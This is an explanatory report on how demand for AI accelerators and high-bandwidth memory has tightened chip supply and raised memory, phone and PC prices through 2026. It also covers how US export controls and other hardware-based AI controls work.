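# How AI chip demand affects other hardware, and what that means for hardware-based controls on AI

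## How chips are made and what governments control

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training and running AI models. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors and Google's tensor processing units. The small group of companies that produces accelerators and their memory also makes chips for phones, personal computers, cars and ordinary servers, so a surge of AI orders leaves less factory capacity for those products. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that data centres will consume between 50 and 70 per cent of all memory chips produced in 2026.

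Governments also take an interest in these factories because AI depends on the chips they make. Hardware-based controls are policies that limit or monitor AI by limiting or monitoring the chips and machines it needs. Since 2022, for example, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and researchers have proposed going further by building features into chips that would report or limit their use. These controls work only while advanced chips are hard to get by other means. A worldwide shortage affects how hard they are to get, but analysts disagree about whether it makes the controls stronger or weaker.

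### From wafer to server

Production starts with a wafer, a silicon disc on which a factory (a "fab") prints many copies of a chip at once. The industry usually measures a fab's capacity in wafers. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading American designers of accelerators, send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the processors on its most advanced lines. These lines have names such as "5-nanometre" and "3-nanometre", where a smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area.

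Many other products are made on the same production lines. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the four designers used only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge wafers for logic chips, which process data rather than store it, in 2024 and 2025. Phones, PCs and networking equipment account for much of the rest.

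TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) attributed 66 per cent of the company's revenue to high-performance computing, 22 per cent to smartphones and 4 per cent to cars. This does not necessarily contradict the evidence above, because high-performance computing also includes processors for PCs and ordinary servers, revenue reflects prices as well as wafer counts, and the call covers a later period. The overlap between AI and other products is growing. Epoch AI expects AI to take a larger share of advanced lines as Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to the 3-nanometre process, and TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools to make more 3-nanometre chips.

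An accelerator also needs memory, and three kinds matter here. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the working memory of computers, phones and servers, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps its contents without power, so it stores data in phones, memory cards and solid-state drives. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of four to sixteen thin DRAM chips with vertical wires running through them. The manufacturer supplies the stack for mounting right beside the processor, where its short, dense connections deliver data far faster than separate memory modules could.

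Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025, up from roughly half at the start of 2024. One reason is that newer chips have more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in the older H200.

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. They also make about 95 per cent of the world's ordinary DRAM, according to CSIS. This is the closest link between AI and consumer hardware, because the three firms can use their factory space to make either HBM for accelerators or memory for laptops and cars. HBM uses more wafer capacity per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM.

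Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one accelerator. TSMC's version, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. Fewer everyday products compete for this step because, like HBM, it is used almost entirely for AI. The four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025. After TSMC expanded, their share settled at roughly 80 to 85 per cent.

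The finished accelerators go into servers, which also need more common parts. *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High*, from the semiconductor analysis firm TechInsights, points out that AI servers use large amounts of ordinary DRAM and solid-state storage on top of their HBM. They also need general-purpose processors (CPUs) to coordinate the work. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July 2026 that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, were reviving demand for CPUs in data centres, and that nearly all the companies designing these CPUs were TSMC customers. An order for AI servers therefore adds to demand for leading-edge wafers through both the accelerators and the CPUs.

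New factories relieve the pressure slowly. A fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to "ramp it up", Wei said, according to the industry site SemiWiki. During the ramp, engineers adjust a very long sequence of manufacturing steps until enough of the chips on each wafer work. TSMC currently estimates that a new generation of process takes five to seven years to go from development to volume production.

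The opening dates of plants already under way roughly indicate when supply can grow. TSMC expects volume production to begin at a new 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, in the first half of 2027, at its second Arizona fab later that year, and at its second Japanese fab in 2028, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. In October 2026, the company added another Tainan fab, planned for the first half of 2028, as Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reported. New memory plants are due at about the same time. Micron does not expect to open its two new Idaho plants before 2027, and Tom's Hardware's *HBM is eating your RAM* reports that the company's planned HBM plant in Hiroshima is due to begin production in 2028.

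### Three kinds of hardware-based control

Governments that want some control over advanced AI can regulate hardware more easily than data, algorithms or finished models. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: large training runs need physical sites that use a lot of power, sellers can withhold chips from particular buyers, and the number of operations is a rough but measurable proxy for what a model can do. Hardware is also easier to control because so few companies make the parts.

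Governments currently control AI chips mainly through export rules. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of goods that exporters need a licence to send to certain destinations. For the most sensitive combinations of product and destination, it applies a "presumption of denial", which means that applicants should expect a refusal. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains that, under the foreign direct product rule, US controls can also apply to chips made in foreign factories with American technology, software or equipment. This rule allows the US to regulate processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

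To decide which processors need a licence, the bureau uses a measure of speed called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. The factor of 2 follows an industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied.

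In the bureau's example, a chip can perform 150 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP, 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800, so doubling the speed by halving the precision leaves TPP unchanged. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the results.

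A TPP of 4,800 is also the main threshold. Chips below it can still be controlled based on their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more falls into the strictest category if its density is at least 5.92. For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of about 6.7, so the strictest rules apply. If its area were 1,000 square millimetres, its density would be 2 and it would fall outside the entry. Without the second measure, a buyer could assemble a powerful cluster out of small, efficient chips that each stayed under the limit.

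The entry does not cover most consumer hardware. It excludes chips with a TPP under 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, such as phone processors and many gaming graphics cards. A chip that exceeds the threshold several times over may still be considered for sale to China. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed some sales to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000, including Nvidia's H200, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

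The bureau applies a separate test to memory, controlling HBM that transfers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack. This limit covers stacked memory but not the ordinary DRAM in phones and PCs. The bureau does not apply the test to HBM already packaged with a processor, because the rules treat the whole accelerator as a processor.

The United States also restricts the machines that make chips, including the lithography systems that print the finest patterns. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these systems, so the United States had to negotiate with the Netherlands, and also with Japan, to bring their equipment rules closer to its own. Unlike controls on chips, controls on machines slow a country's efforts to build its own supply.

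The second kind of control applies to AI developers who use more than a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A chip exactly at the 4,800 threshold performs at most 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need about 39 days at full speed to reach 10²⁵. Real training runs take longer because the chips run well below full speed.

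A US executive order of October 2023 set a similar rule. It required reports from developers whose training runs passed a set threshold and from cloud companies that hosted very large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Both the European and American rules relied on companies to report their own figures, and Ansari found no independent technical means of checking them.

The third kind of control, a hardware-enabled mechanism, would be a feature in a chip or its firmware that reports, verifies or restricts how someone uses the chip. Such a mechanism might estimate the chip's location, count its operations, or stop it working without a valid licence. Existing chips have some of the necessary components, such as performance counters, but Ansari rates the designs that treaties would need most as the least mature.

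Such mechanisms are attractive because export rules act at the moment of sale. Once a chip has left the exporter, the rules alone give the government no way to check who is using it, whether a dealer has passed it on through another country, or whether a restricted company is renting time on it from abroad. (A rule of November 2026 addresses remote access.) Diversion is the general term for restricted chips, or the use of them, reaching people the rules were meant to exclude.

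### The Entity List and the 1260H list

Two American lists of Chinese companies come up constantly in arguments about memory, and people often run them together.

The Commerce Department's Entity List is an export control that names companies and other bodies the US government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them controlled goods and, in many cases, other American goods. The department can and does grant licences, so the list is not a total ban on trade. It also does not forbid American companies from buying a listed firm's products, though they may need a licence to send the firm technical specifications. As of September 2025, the list also had gaps in its coverage of companies related to listed firms. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Honor, a phone business that could resume dealings with American suppliers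 after Huawei sold it in 2020.

The Pentagon's 1260H list, named after a section of the defence authorisation act for 2021, identifies companies that the department has determined to be linked to China's military. A later act bars the Pentagon, with some exceptions, from contracting with listed companies from June 2026. The listing does not stop American firms from exporting to those companies or private businesses from buying their chips. But it does make such purchases politically awkward, which helps explain why Apple has been arguing in Washington for limited use of Chinese memory.

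China's two main memory makers show how the two lists differ. YMTC, which makes NAND flash, is on both the Pentagon's list and the Entity List. CXMT, the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, is only on the Pentagon's list, but it faces a separate export rule covering goods for making advanced chips. The Pentagon briefly took both companies off its list in February 2026 and then put them back, for reasons CSIS describes as unexplained.

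### US rules from 2022 to 2025

The main steps, drawn largely from the Congressional Research Service's chronology, were these:

- October 2022: The bureau introduces licence requirements for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. They cover Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responds with the A800 and H800, which have a slower link between chips (400 gigabytes per second, down from 600).
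- October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplifies the chip thresholds, and the new tests of total performance and density catch the A800 and H800. The rule also extends to more countries and to companies elsewhere with Chinese parents. It takes effect on 17 November, and Nvidia announces another set of chips for China, including the H20.
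- December 2024: The bureau adds HBM and advanced-packaging equipment to the controls on China, and puts 140 more companies on the Entity List.
- January 2025: The bureau issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world. The United States and 18 partner countries would be exempt. Most other countries would face a cap on the total computing power each company could send there, and China, Russia and North Korea would face a presumption of denial.
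- May 2025: Two days before companies have to comply, the new administration tells its officers not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) promises a formal repeal and a replacement.
- July to September 2025: Having restricted the H20 that spring, the government agrees to license its sale in China in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. In September the bureau withdraws, from the end of the year, a standing permission that let Samsung's and SK Hynix's named plants in China receive American equipment without individual licences.
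- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to China for a 25 per cent fee, as the legal news service JD Supra reported.

### What makes a control durable

A control's durability is how long and how completely it keeps doing what it was meant to do. This breaks down into three questions, and a control can do well on one while failing another.

A control can fail to deny access even when everyone complies with it. The H800 chip met the October 2022 thresholds, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for one of its language models. A control can also lose its effect if Chinese factories produce adequate substitutes or if developers learn to get the same capability from less computation.

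If officials cannot tell where chips go after the sale, they cannot punish diversion or say with much confidence how well the rule is working. Low smuggling figures might mean that little smuggling is happening or that few people are looking for it.

The American record suggests that governments may not keep controls on AI hardware and development in force. The executive order on reporting lasted about fifteen months, and the Diffusion Rule never reached its compliance date. The H20 chip went from restricted to licensed within a year, although its design had not changed.

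## How AI orders raise the price of other chips

Orders for AI accelerators affect phones and PCs mainly through memory. When manufacturers move wafers from ordinary DRAM to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each wafer yields fewer gigabytes, and other buyers bid up the price of the ordinary DRAM that remains.

### Why HBM uses so much of a wafer

A gigabyte of HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, although estimates vary. Part of the difference is that HBM dies, the individual chips on a wafer, hold less data per square millimetre. They give up some of their area to through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that carry power and data between layers. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) compare two SK Hynix products in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, an article for the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis. DDR4, an older type of PC and server memory, holds 0.296 gigabits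 per square millimetre, while HBM3 holds 0.16. On area alone, HBM3 therefore needs 0.296 ÷ 0.16 = 1.85 times as much silicon per gigabit as DDR4.

Stacking causes further losses, because one bad bond can ruin a stack of otherwise good dies. In a simplified calculation by Patel and colleagues, each bond succeeds 99 per cent of the time. A stack with eight memory dies on top of a base die has eight bonds, so 0.99⁸, or 92 per cent, of these stacks work. With twelve memory dies, 0.99¹², or about 89 per cent, work (the article gives 87). Dividing 1.85 by 0.89 raises the ratio to about 2.1.

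Faulty dies on the wafer itself account for the rest, and Patel and colleagues think this is the bigger yield problem. Each HBM die has to pass power up to the dies above it, and DRAM tolerates heat badly. For the ratio to rise from 2.1 to 3, an HBM wafer would have to lose about 30 per cent more of its potential output to faulty dies than an ordinary wafer does. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025), which relays estimates from Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, gives a higher ratio of four for HBM, and 1.7 for GDDR7, the memory in new graphics cards.

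To convert a line, manufacturers need to change the design and add tools to etch and fill the vias and to put contacts on both sides of the wafer. Patel and colleagues identify the via tools as the main bottleneck.

### From fewer wafers to higher prices

Suppose that manufacturers have 100 wafers, all for ordinary DRAM, and that each wafer makes one unit of memory. They then move 20 wafers to HBM, at a ratio of three to one:

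- Ordinary DRAM falls from 100 units to 80, a drop of 20 per cent.
- HBM output is 20 ÷ 3, or about 6.7 units.
- Total memory falls to 86.7 units, a drop of about 13 per cent.

With a ratio of four, the total supply of memory would fall by 15 per cent. The supply of ordinary DRAM would still fall by 20 per cent, and this figure is the one that matters to laptop makers because they cannot use HBM instead.

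How far the price rises depends on how readily buyers cut back. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 0.3, a 1 per cent price rise reduces purchases by about 0.3 per cent. If the elasticity stays constant, then:

new price ÷ old price = (new quantity ÷ old quantity)^(−1 ÷ elasticity)

At an elasticity of 0.3, cutting supply to 80 per cent of its previous level multiplies the price by 0.8^(−1 ÷ 0.3), or about 2.1. At an elasticity of 1, where buyers keep their total spending constant, the same cut multiplies the price by 1.25. Both elasticities are assumptions, and the example illustrates the mechanism rather than estimating what happened.

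AI servers also need ordinary DRAM. Suppose their owners buy the output of another 10 wafers, whatever the price. That leaves 70 units for other buyers, and the price rises to 3.3 times the original if the elasticity of demand is 0.3, or 1.4 times if it is 1. A modest extra purchase raises the price sharply when other buyers have few alternatives.

Real buyers may cut back even less than the lower elasticity implies. Pant (2026), in *Forecast*, a March outlook from the research firm Gartner, predicted that a 6.3 per cent undersupply would raise DRAM prices by 125 per cent in 2026. By the same formula, that implies an elasticity of about 0.08. The comparison is loose, because an industry analyst's "undersupply" is not quite the same as a fall in quantity along a fixed demand curve. Demand also could not stay this insensitive through a larger shock. At an elasticity of 0.08, a 20 per cent cut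 in supply would raise prices about sixteenfold, and some buyers would drop out well before that. Pant expected DRAM demand from phones and PCs, measured in gigabytes, to fall by 7 per cent.

The example is also unrealistic because total output falls. Pant forecast that DRAM revenue would grow by 151 per cent, which, after adjusting for the forecast price rise (2.51 ÷ 2.25), implies that manufacturers would ship about 12 per cent more memory than in 2025. The shortage exists because demand has grown much faster than that, while HBM's heavy use of wafers has limited how much output can grow.

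### Which components AI uses most

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four leading American designers used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic chips. The HBM share is by value. A more detailed quarterly version gives about 90 per cent of HBM, 87 per cent of CoWoS and 10 per cent of advanced logic. The two versions make different assumptions, including how long before a chip's sale its parts were made. The gap between them is a fair indication of how precise such estimates are.

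Few of the numbers are public, so Epoch AI estimates them from company accounts. To estimate demand, it uses each designer's revenue to infer how many accelerators the company sold, then adds chips that were still in stock or that export rules had kept from being sold. It multiplies these numbers by the amount of silicon, packaging and memory in each chip model, allows for faulty parts, and assigns the result to the quarter when the factories probably did the work.

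On the supply side, TSMC publishes its revenue by process generation, and in the last quarter of 2025 it earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At an assumed $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, which Epoch AI scales up to 445,000 to include other manufacturers. For HBM, Epoch AI starts from Micron's estimates of the world market, which were $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

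The model then runs 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs to produce a range around each estimate. Some results are close to other analysts' figures. For example, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 69 per cent, and TrendForce puts it at 68. The model's estimates for single quarters are less reliable than those for whole years.

HBM became much scarcer during this period. The four designers' share of HBM rose from about 66 per cent in 2024 to 97 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia's newer chips have far more memory, and its spending on HBM nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the market only doubled. Export controls also contributed. When the United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, Chinese purchases fell, which shifted supply to American designers without increasing it.

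In 2025, AI competed with consumer products for memory far more than for processors. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre logic wafers than the four AI designers combined.

That distinction has weakened in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* covers only 2024 and 2025, but estimates that Epoch AI collected from industry analysts put TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000–110,000 at the end of 2026. With more packaging capacity, TSMC can finish more accelerators, which raises demand for its logic wafers.

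Data centres are also buying more CPUs to run AI agents. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), the market research firm Counterpoint Research found that AI data centres have gone from four GPUs per CPU to two, and that the ratio may approach one to one. CPUs were already hard to get by the spring, and price rises as high as 15 per cent were forecast. Each additional CPU also adds to demand for ordinary memory. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, each CPU has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM attached, almost three times as much as in the previous generation.

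### How much of the world's memory goes to AI?

Published answers range from about 20 to 70 per cent. They differ so much because they measure different things.

The lowest figure comes from a *Commercial Times* forecast, which TrendForce relayed in December 2025, that AI will take nearly 20 per cent of the world's DRAM capacity in 2026. The forecast starts with 3 exabytes (3 billion gigabytes) of high-speed memory for AI, which is 7.5 per cent of the global capacity of 40 exabytes. The share rises to nearly 20 per cent after an adjustment for the extra wafer capacity that HBM and GDDR7 take up. Because the forecast concerns high-speed memory, it appears to leave out most of the ordinary DRAM in AI servers. The 3 exabytes is based on assumptions about how much memory services such as ChatGPT and Gemini will need, not on a count of orders.

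At the high end, CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* puts data centres' share of memory output in 2026 at roughly 70 per cent, the top of the 50 to 70 per cent range in CSIS's other briefing. The figure covers all data centres, including those that run company databases and websites, and memory chips in general, not just DRAM. CSIS does not specify whether it measures output in gigabytes, wafers or revenue, and the share can differ depending on the measure. Pant, for example, forecast that servers would take 38 per cent of DRAM by quantity in 2026 but 45 per cent by revenue.

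In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month for Stargate, its data-centre programme. CSIS equates that to about 40 per cent of global output. A letter of intent sets out a plan and does not usually commit the buyer to a purchase, but news reports have often treated the wafers as memory that OpenAI is already consuming.

*Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026), a report from the research arm of the investment firm Contrary, cites the South Korean presidential adviser Kim Yong-beom, who said that OpenAI wanted the wafers for 2029. The 40 per cent is therefore a share of a future industry that is larger than the current one. In February 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix could make about 1.3 million wafers a month between them, so 900,000 would have been nearly 70 per cent of their combined capacity.

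The data-centre figures are the most relevant for the effect on other buyers in 2026, because a phone maker loses a wafer whether it goes to an accelerator or to a server in the same data centre. However, these figures overstate AI's own share by an unknown amount.

### Prices to late 2026

Large buyers of memory chips negotiate a contract price for a set period, usually a quarter, while smaller ones often pay the spot price for immediate delivery. The contract price of a 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the current standard memory for PCs and servers, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Older memory has become expensive too, with an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs reaching a record $27.50 in October 2026.

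DRAM of all types cost an average of $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026. Server modules cost about $1 per gigabit at the peak of the previous boom, in 2018, though the two measures are not quite comparable.

TrendForce's revenue estimates show how quickly the market changed. *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) provides the starting point. Later figures come from I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*, Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) and 박's Korean report *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026). The two amounts marked "about" are calculated from the growth rates.

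| Quarter | DRAM revenue, US$ billion | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 41.4 | +30.9% |
| Q4 2025 | about 53.6 | +29.4% |
| Q1 2026 | about 97.0 | about +81% |
| Q2 2026 | 154.7 | +59.5% |
| Q3 2026 | 192.6 | +24.5% |

Counterpoint's estimates are similar. It puts DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at just under $200 billion, 369 per cent more than a year earlier, and says that shipments grew by about 4 per cent. The Chinese business site 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) specifies that the growth in shipments is since the previous quarter, so the two percentages can't be combined to calculate how much prices rose over the year.

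If shipments grew over the year by the 12 per cent that Pant's forecast implied, while revenue grew 4.69-fold, prices were about 4.2 times as high (4.69 ÷ 1.12). For the quarter alone, dividing TrendForce's revenue growth by Counterpoint's shipment growth (1.245 ÷ 1.04) gives an estimated price rise of about 20 per cent. On any of these calculations, higher prices account for nearly all the extra revenue.

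*Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026), written for Counterpoint, reports that NAND flash revenue rose by around 400 per cent in a year and shipments by 14 per cent. Prices were therefore about 4.4 times as high (5 ÷ 1.14). Data centres buy a lot of NAND for solid-state drives, although it does not go into HBM. NAND also competes with DRAM for factory space. According to Burch, Samsung announced in November 2025 that it would switch some of its Korean NAND production to DRAM.

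Prices are still rising, but more slowly. TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 90 to 95 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. For the fourth quarter, it expects a rise of 10 to 15 per cent, or 15 to 20 per cent with HBM included. 박 attributes the slowdown to multi-year supply contracts, which now cap the price of about half of all purchases, and to phone and PC makers struggling to absorb further increases. One NAND benchmark stayed flat in October after 21 months of rises. However, TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise faster again in early 2027.

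### What caused the shortage?

The usual explanation is that manufacturers moved capacity to HBM because it was more profitable. Jishnu and Ansari made this case for the data firm S&P Global in January 2026, in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*. It fits the early stages of the shortage well. LaPedus reports in *SK Hynix' Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM* that Counterpoint found shortages emerged in the third quarter of 2025 as the big suppliers cut their output of older DRAM.

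It fits 2026 less well. ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reported that ordinary DRAM prices surged in the second quarter, while HBM prices were lower than a year before. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* found HBM selling at close to the same price as ordinary memory. If the two sell for the same price per gigabyte and HBM takes three times the wafer capacity, a wafer of ordinary DRAM brings in three times as much revenue. Manufacturers would then have reason to move wafers back to ordinary DRAM. Contracts with accelerator designers limit such moves, and so does the prospect of higher HBM prices. Counterpoint expects the price of the newest generation, HBM4, to approach $4 per gigabit.

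HBM's share of DRAM revenue has fallen. It was about 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate of HBM sales and TrendForce's total for DRAM. Counterpoint reports that HBM revenue had almost doubled a year later, but the whole market had grown so much faster that HBM's share would be only about 10 per cent. If HBM sold for the same price per bit as ordinary DRAM and needed three times as much wafer area per bit, that 10 per cent of revenue would still correspond to about a quarter of the wafers. HBM continues to limit the supply of ordinary DRAM, though it is probably not what has driven prices up this year.

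Demand for server memory better explains that. Revenue from DDR, the ordinary memory in PCs and servers, rose by 500 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Revenue from LPDDR, the low-power type that phones and some AI servers use, rose by almost 400 per cent. Counterpoint attributes much of this growth to AI agents and the CPU servers they run on.

The way manufacturers have allocated their output also suggests that AI orders raise the price of other chips. Evertiq reported that manufacturers assigned most of their additional capacity to servers in the second quarter. In the third quarter, North American cloud companies finished negotiating their long-term agreements and then ordered more server memory. These companies accept higher prices to secure supply, so makers of other products have to pay those prices or go without. Some of the servers have little to do with AI, and the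 published figures do not separate them from AI servers.

Manufacturers also entered the boom with little room to expand. When memory prices collapsed in 2022 and 2023, all three cut production. According to Burch, trade restrictions also led Korean companies to store old but working machines that they would normally have sold to cheaper producers, because they feared the United States would punish them if the tools ended up in China. This left the market vulnerable, but it doesn't explain the timing of the shortage. The industry still had enough DRAM in stock for 9.5 weeks of demand in July 2025, but only enough for three weeks by early December.

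Buyers stockpiled some of that memory. Lenovo said in November 2025 that it was holding about 50 per cent more than usual, and Counterpoint's analysts describe customers who have stopped haggling over price and concentrate on getting supply. Stockpiling out of fear of a shortage can make the shortage worse, and it probably made prices rise faster in late 2025. It is less plausible as the main cause a year later, because companies cannot keep adding to their reserves indefinitely, especially at four times the price, and the cloud companies are installing the memory they buy.

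Export controls have also caused stockpiling. In the last quarter of 2024, just before the American limits on HBM took effect, about 36 per cent of the world's HBM went somewhere other than the four designers that Epoch AI tracks. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent around 7 million stacks to Chinese companies that December alone. But this stockpiling happened almost a year before the general surge in prices and involved a kind of memory that PC and phone makers do not use.

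Most contentiously, Burch suggests that OpenAI may be causing the shortage deliberately, by buying more memory than it needs so that people cannot run capable AI models on their own devices. In Burch's calculation, OpenAI buys 900,000 wafers a month for a year, or 10.8 million in total. Stargate, at its planned 10 gigawatts, needs 3 million of Nvidia's GB200 boards, and each board uses about half a wafer of memory. Burch's appendix puts the total need at 3 million wafers, less than a third of the purchase.

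The calculation contains an arithmetic mistake, since 3 million boards at half a wafer each would need only 1.5 million wafers. Correcting it makes the apparent excess larger. The more serious problem is the 10.8 million figure, which treats a non-binding plan for 2029 as a year of purchases at the maximum rate. The calculation also uses an older generation of boards, whose GPUs each have 192 gigabytes of HBM, while Patel and colleagues expect about a terabyte in Nvidia's Rubin Ultra. Burch offers the motive only as a hypothesis and concedes that buying ahead for future needs is the most straightforward explanation.

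OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, lent the theory some support when he called it "quite terrible" that so much scarce DRAM sits in personal computers. He later said that people had taken the remark out of context. The remark shows that OpenAI wants the memory, but a company can want memory for its own servers without planning to deprive laptops of it.

Another version of the claim blames the manufacturers, who have a clearer motive. TechInsights expects Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to make about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. With so few competitors, each can see that expanding too fast would lower its own prices, so they could all limit expansion without a secret agreement. But they did add capacity in 2026, and TrendForce found their inventories at historic lows in the second quarter. Low inventories are good evidence that the manufacturers are not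 hoarding finished chips, though they may still have been slow to invest in new factories.

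## What the shortage did to consumer and business hardware

Manufacturers shipped about a fifth fewer phones and PCs in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and charged more for them. Phone and PC makers, whose memory bills have quadrupled, have absorbed some of the cost, raised prices, put less memory in each device and dropped models that no longer make money. These changes have been worst for people who buy cheap devices.

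### Phones

Phone shipments fell to 255.3 million in the third quarter of 2026, down 22.0 per cent on a year earlier, according to *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) by the market research firm IDC. That is the steepest annual fall IDC has recorded in any quarter. Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3* reported that IDC's rival Omdia counted 254.7 million phones, a fall of 20 per cent. The percentages differ mainly because the two firms have different counts for 2025. Both firms measure deliveries to shops and distributors, which can differ from sales to the public.

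Phone shipments fell suddenly. According to Omdia, they were up 1 per cent in the first quarter and down only 4 per cent in the second, although memory prices had been rising since 2025. Phone makers probably had stocks and fixed-price contracts to use up first. IDC says the pressure moved from manufacturers to consumers in the third quarter, and many consumers kept their old phones.

Omdia's figures show which companies lost sales. The last column and the row for other companies are approximate because they are calculated from the other figures.

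| Company | Shipments, Q3 2026 (millions) | Change from Q3 2025 | Change in units (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 57.8 | −5% | −3 |
| Apple | 56.5 | flat | 0 |
| Xiaomi | 30.7 | −29% | −13 |
| Oppo, with Realme and OnePlus | 23.4 | −39% | −15 |
| Vivo | 19.3 | −33% | −10 |
| All others | 67.0 | −26% | −24 |
| Total | 254.7 | −20% | −64 |

Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, which sell many inexpensive Android phones, account for nearly 60 per cent of the lost units. Samsung and Apple account for about 5 per cent, and their combined market share rose from roughly 37 to 45 per cent.

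The shortage affects cheap phones more because memory makes up more of their price. At the third quarter's average DRAM price of $1.90 per gigabit, the 4 gigabytes in a basic phone would cost about $61, which is most of the price of a $100 phone. The 12 gigabytes in an expensive phone would cost about $182, less than a fifth of the price of a $1,000 phone. These figures exclude storage. Actual costs depend on each company's contracts and the type of memory, but memory would still make up more of a cheap phone's price.

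IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (December 2025) estimated that memory made up 15 to 20 per cent of the parts cost of a mid-range phone and 10 to 15 per cent for a flagship. IDC now says that memory costs have risen by about 350 per cent since last year. With that increase, the parts for an otherwise unchanged mid-range phone would cost 53 to 70 per cent more (0.15 × 3.5 and 0.20 × 3.5), and those for a flagship would cost 35 to 53 per cent more.

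Manufacturers have avoided some of this by changing their phones. Omdia reports that the big mass-market brands are adjusting how much memory and storage they fit, selling fewer versions of each model and concentrating on more profitable ones. Retail prices have still risen by about 15 per cent worldwide in 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research estimate. *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), which cites that estimate, is a survey of the shortage that Anthropic's Claude model compiled from company and press reports, so its figures are second-hand.

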